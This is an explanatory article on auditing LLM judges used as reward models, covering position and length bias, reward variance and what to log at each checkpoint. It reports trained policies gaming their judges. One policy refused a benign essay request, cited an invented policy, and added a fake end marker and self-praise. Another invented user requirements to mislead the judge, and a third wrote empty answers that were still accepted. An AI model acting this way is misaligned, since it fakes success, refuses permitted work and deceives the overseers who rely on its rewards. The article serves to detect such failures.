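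The judge may have changed even if no alarm goes off. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that shuffling the answer options on a 77-question law-school admission test made no significant difference to any model. But McNemar's exact test can't reach the 5% level unless at least six answers change from right to wrong or the reverse, so a model could have lost five questions, or 6.5 percentage points, without a significant result. The paper therefore adds an equivalence test on a larger set of questions to check whether the data rule out a difference larger than a chosen limit.

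A developer can do the same by requiring the 90% confidence interval for the change to lie within, say, 5 points of zero. With a standard error of 2.1 points, the interval extends 3.5 points either way, so the judge passes only if the measured change is within about 1.5 points of zero. If the change is larger than that but below the alarm threshold, the result is unresolved and the developer needs more pairs.

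After an alarm, the developer should check how often the better answer came first in the recent training data and correct any skew. Restarting from the last checkpoint that passed is then safer than continuing from the biased one, because Mishra and colleagues' models recovered unevenly.

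## How does a judge's shortcut show up in the model trained against it?

Developers usually freeze a judge once it is trained, then use its scores to train the policy. Each update makes highly scored answers more common, so the answers the judge scores keep changing. A shortcut steers the policy only if it gives some of the policy's answers to a prompt a higher reward than others. A length shortcut can do this because the policy controls how much it writes, but a position shortcut usually can't because the developer decides which answer comes first.

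### A fixed slot gives every answer the same bonus

A pairwise judge compares the policy's answer with another answer. In a typical setup, described in *RRC* (2026), the policy writes this reference answer by always choosing its most probable next token. The reward for each sampled answer is the probability that the judge prefers it to the reference. If the prompt always labels the sampled answer "Response A", that answer always comes first.

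Suppose a judge would score four answers 4, 5, 6 and 7, but adds 2 points to any answer shown first. If each answer is shown first when it is scored, the scores become 6, 7, 8 and 9. The group mean also rises by 2, so the advantages stay the same and the bonus doesn't affect the update.

The bonus doesn't cancel if the slot varies within a group. If a judge always picks the first answer, and a group has eight equally good answers, four shown first and four shown second, the first four get an advantage of +1 and the other four get −1. If slots are assigned randomly, these errors average out over many updates, but they add noise to each one. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports fixing the slot once per prompt so that position bias would cancel within each group.

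Cancellation also fails when the reward has a ceiling. Beam's judge assigns one of five levels, which the developers map onto a scale from 0 to 1. If the levels are evenly spaced, a bonus of one level lifts an answer from 0.75 to 1, but an answer that already deserved 1 can't rise. The two answers then get the same reward, so training can't favor the better one.

Yes-or-no verdicts are the extreme case. If an answer wins with probability p and earns 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, then

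reward variance = p × (1 − p)

| Win rate | Reward variance | Groups of eight in which every answer gets the same reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 80% | 0.16 | 17% |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 66% |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 92% |

At a 95% win rate, all eight answers win in about two thirds of the groups, so those groups contribute nothing to the update. In the rest, usually one answer loses and seven win. The loser gets an advantage of −2.65 and each winner gets +0.38. With a biased judge, which answer loses is mostly chance, so the large penalty does little to teach the model which answers are worse.

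Suppose a judge picks the first answer regardless of content in a random 90% of comparisons and decides the rest on merit. When listed first, a good answer that would beat the reference 80% of the time on merit wins 98% of the time, and a poor one that would win 20% wins 92%. Telling the two apart takes about 29 times as many verdicts as it would with a judge that always decided on merit. Judging each answer in both positions removes the advantage of being listed first, but it can't recover the information lost in comparisons decided by position.

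*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves more generally that low reward variance can make training with policy gradient methods, such as GRPO, arbitrarily slow, even if the reward model ranks answers perfectly. The variance also depends on the policy, so a reward model that works well for one policy can give another almost no training signal.

A high win rate may come from position bias or from a policy that has become better than the reference. Swapping the slots separates the two explanations. If the policy wins 95% of comparisons when its answer is shown first and 93% when it is shown second, the developer needs a stronger reference. If the win rate instead falls to 35% in the second slot, much of the policy's reward comes from the slot. When the reference answer comes from the current policy, as in *RRC*, the two answers should be about equally good, so an average reward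 far above 0.5 suggests, even without a swap, that the judge favours the policy's slot.

### Length is a bonus that the policy can raise

Now suppose the eight answers are equally good but differ in length. Four have 200 tokens and score 5.0, and four have 300 tokens and score 5.1. The standard deviation is 0.05, so the longer answers get an advantage of +1 and the shorter ones −1. The 0.1-point length preference determines the whole update. A 2-point position bonus would have had no effect on it, because all eight answers would have received the same bonus.

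In most groups the answers also differ in quality, which weakens the effect of length. But the features that make an answer good vary from prompt to prompt, while a length preference pushes in the same direction every time. As the policy's answers get longer, they can also exceed the lengths on which the developer tested the judge.

*Beam Model Technical Report* describes a common countermeasure, which is to subtract a linear penalty on answer length from the reward. The penalty exactly cancels the judge's preference for longer answers only if that preference is also linear. If the preference flattens out as answers grow, as FiMi-RM's developers found, a penalty strong enough for short answers would be too strong for long ones and could train the policy to leave out useful detail.

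### What to log at each policy checkpoint

While a judge is in training, the developer keeps the answers fixed and watches the judge change. During policy training the roles are reversed. Running a frozen judge on the old probe set again would only repeat the earlier result, apart from sampling noise. The developer should instead keep a fixed set of prompts out of training, have the policy answer them at each checkpoint, and record four things:

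1. The length of the answers, including the share that are very short and the share that hit the length limit.
2. The reward at matched length.
3. The score from a stronger judge that plays no part in the training.
4. The judge's order gap on the policy's current answers, measured against the same kind of reference that the reward uses.

You can measure the order gap without gold labels if you show the judge every pair in both orders. It is also worth logging the share of training groups in which every answer earns the same reward, since the training run already produces the data.

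Reward at matched length shows how much of a rise in reward remains after allowing for longer answers. In this invented example, the developer sorts the answers into two length bands:

| | Up to 300 tokens | Over 300 tokens | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% of answers, reward 5.0 | 40% of answers, reward 6.0 | 5.4 |
| Checkpoint | 20% of answers, reward 5.1 | 80% of answers, reward 6.1 | 5.9 |

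The average reward rose by 0.5. If the checkpoint's answers had kept the original mix of lengths, the average would have been 0.6 × 5.1 + 0.4 × 6.1 = 5.5, a rise of only 0.1. The other 0.4 came from the shift towards longer answers. Narrower length bands would make this estimate more accurate, as long as each band contains enough answers from both checkpoints.

This calculation can't show whether the extra length was useful. The stronger judge's score offers some evidence, because it should rise too if the longer answers are better. But that judge may share the training judge's preference for length, so the developer should run the length tests on both.

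Scores from outside the training loop can also help developers decide when to abandon a training recipe. Beam's developers tracked its Elo rating, which is computed from wins and losses as in chess, on their in-house arena. The rating peaked early and then collapsed under their first recipe, as the policy exploited its reward model, but rose throughout training under the final one. To check the arena against human judgment, they compared its prediction that Beam would beat another model, GLM 5.2, in 56.5% of comparisons with the choices of human raters, who preferred Beam in 56.3%. This covers only one pair of models, but without any such check, developers can't know whether to trust the outside score.

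### A policy that fooled the second judge too

The experiment by Liu and colleagues shows how a second judge can fail. They trained policies based on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B for up to 1,200 steps. In the main experiments, the judge scored one answer at a time from 0 to 9, so answer order could not affect its scores. At successive checkpoints, both the training judge and gpt-oss-120b, the source of the gold labels, scored each policy's answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

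With the score-only judges, most policies eventually earned the maximum reward of 9 while gpt-oss-120b's scores fell. Larger judges let those scores peak higher and delayed the fall, but didn't prevent it. Adding a KL penalty, which lowers the policy's reward as it moves away from its starting behaviour, didn't stop the decline at any of the four strengths tested with the largest of these judges.

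The training reward again approached 9 with judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters that reasoned in writing. This time gpt-oss-120b's scores also rose, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. A developer who saw only these two curves would have concluded that the training had worked.

In one example, the Llama policy was asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. It refused on the grounds that platform policy forbade such writing, then added a fake end-of-answer marker, praise for its own refusal, and an invented policy that banned this exact request. gpt-oss-120b gave the answer a 9. The researchers found the same strategy throughout the 100 examples they inspected.

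The judges' prompt already included a warning about answers crafted to win a high score, and adding warnings about this specific trick didn't help gpt-oss-120b detect it. The trick also worked on the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, which used a different judge, GPT-4.1. The policy scored 89.6% there on creative writing against Gemini 2.0 Flash, ahead of several far larger models.

The table compares these outcomes with each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b, given as Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that allows for chance, multiplied by 100.

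| Judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-120b's scores for the policies late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only, with written criteria | 89.7 | low |
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | low |
| 8B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b, then GRPO | 89.3 | high |
| 8B, reasoning learned through GRPO alone | 86.0 | low |
| 4B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b, then GRPO | 85.9 | high |
| 4B, reasoning learned through GRPO alone | 85.1 | low |

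The model trained against the judge with the best agreement scored low, and the two 4B judges led to opposite outcomes although their agreement differed by less than a point. The judges that led to high scores had all first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. Liu and colleagues conclude that access to this reasoning is essential for an effective judge. Another possible explanation is that the judges also copied gpt-oss-120b's blind spots, so a policy that learned to fool one of these judges could also fool gpt-oss-120b. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

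gpt-oss-120b wasn't independent of the judges it was used to train. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) uses a similar design, where a large frozen evaluator both labels the training data for smaller judges and serves as the standard for evaluating them. This measures how well the small judges copy the large one, but it can't reveal faults they share. GPT-4.1 is a more independent check, although OpenAI developed both it and gpt-oss-120b. The researchers chose it over Gemini 2.5, Arena-Hard-V2's other default judge, so it's unclear whether a model from another developer would have detected the trick.

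They also tried pairwise judges. The reward for each answer was the share of the other answers in its group that it beat:

reward = number of other answers beaten / (group size − 1)

Comparing the answers in a group with each other removes the need for a reference, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the group size, and training took about six times as long. If the answer being scored always appears first, the position bonus is the same for the whole group and cancels out. If the judge sees each pair only once, in the order the policy produced the answers, the earliest answer always appears first and the last one never does. The group's average reward doesn't measure progress, because one answer's win is another's loss, so the researchers compared the policy with a fixed opponent, GPT-4o.

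The policy trained with the pairwise reasoning judge again learned to deceive. It added requirements to the user's request that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as real and mark down the competing answer. On Arena-Hard-V2's hard prompts, this policy scored 97.2%, which fell to 86.2% after "style control", a statistical adjustment for features such as length and formatting. The 11-point drop suggests that the policy also benefited from GPT-4.1's style preferences.

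The four measures in the log might not expose such a policy, so a person should also read some answers at each checkpoint, especially after a sudden jump in score. Reading 20 random answers gives an 88% chance of seeing a trick that the policy uses in one in ten answers.

### When the answers suddenly became short

Length monitoring should flag falls in answer length as well as rises. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy whose answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens during training with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, decided whether each answer matched a reference solution. As the answers shrank, the policy also moved sharply away from its starting behaviour.

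The policy had stopped solving problems and wrote only a generic line of the kind that introduces a solution. The judge accepted about 90% of these empty answers on a separate set of questions. It had looked reliable on ordinary answers, where its agreement with human graders had a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Testing the judge on ordinary answers couldn't reveal the fault, because there were no empty answers to test until the policy began producing them.

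Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority of five verdicts didn't reliably stop it from accepting empty answers. This made Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct much less likely to accept them for general questions but more likely to accept them for school maths. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct became easier to fool on all five benchmarks. The researchers changed the prompt and the number of votes together, so their results don't isolate the effect of voting.

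Voting also strengthens whichever verdict a judge already gives most often. If the judge accepts an empty answer 90% of the time, a majority of five independent verdicts accepts it 99% of the time. Retraining worked better when Zhao, Liu and colleagues took model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and added 20,000 of these to the training data as wrong answers. Judges trained on this data accepted almost none of the empty answers, and their agreement with people stayed high.

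### Why the audit has to be repeated

A frozen judge can also become less accurate just because the policy improves, without any deception. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* measured this with competition maths problems. The researchers sorted answer-writing models into a weaker, mostly older group, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and a stronger group, which solved 42% to 50%. They trained nine judges on the weaker models' answers, using three base models and three training methods. Each test pair contained a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model.

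All nine judges had lower position-consistent accuracy on the stronger models' answers, with drops ranging from 0.9 to 6.2 points and averaging 3.6. Some of the drop may be because the stronger models' pairs were harder. The researchers could use a problem only if the model got it right in some attempts and wrong in others, which rules out many easy problems for a strong model.

A second comparison avoids this difficulty by testing two sets of judges on the same strong answers. Judges trained on strong answers did better than those trained on weak ones in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 7.6 points, so unfamiliarity itself seems to cause some errors. The study compares different models rather than successive checkpoints of one policy, so judges' performance could drop by a quite different amount during a training run.

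These losses don't show whether position bias grew, because position-consistent accuracy also falls when the judge is wrong in both orders more often. But even a constant position bias will decide more verdicts if the policy's answers become more alike.

Training methods that learn directly from pairs of answers have the same problem. In online direct preference optimisation, the judge picks the better of two answers from the policy, and the policy then trains on that pair. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* notes that these pairs keep changing because the current policy generates them.

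The swap test is easy to repeat. With 400 pairs of current answers, each judged in both orders, the order gap has a standard error of about 2.2 points if a fifth of the verdicts flip. Measuring the length gap requires gold labels for the new answers, so a developer may do it less often, or whenever the average length changes a lot.

If the audit shows a clear decline, the developer can retrain the judge on recent answers. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, judges trained on strong answers evaluated weak answers nearly as well as judges trained on weak ones, with differences between −3.3 and +2.1 points. For two of the three base models, continuing to train the old judge on strong answers worked about as well as starting again. The retrained judge may have acquired new shortcuts, so the developer needs to run the order and length tests on it before using its scores to train the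 policy.
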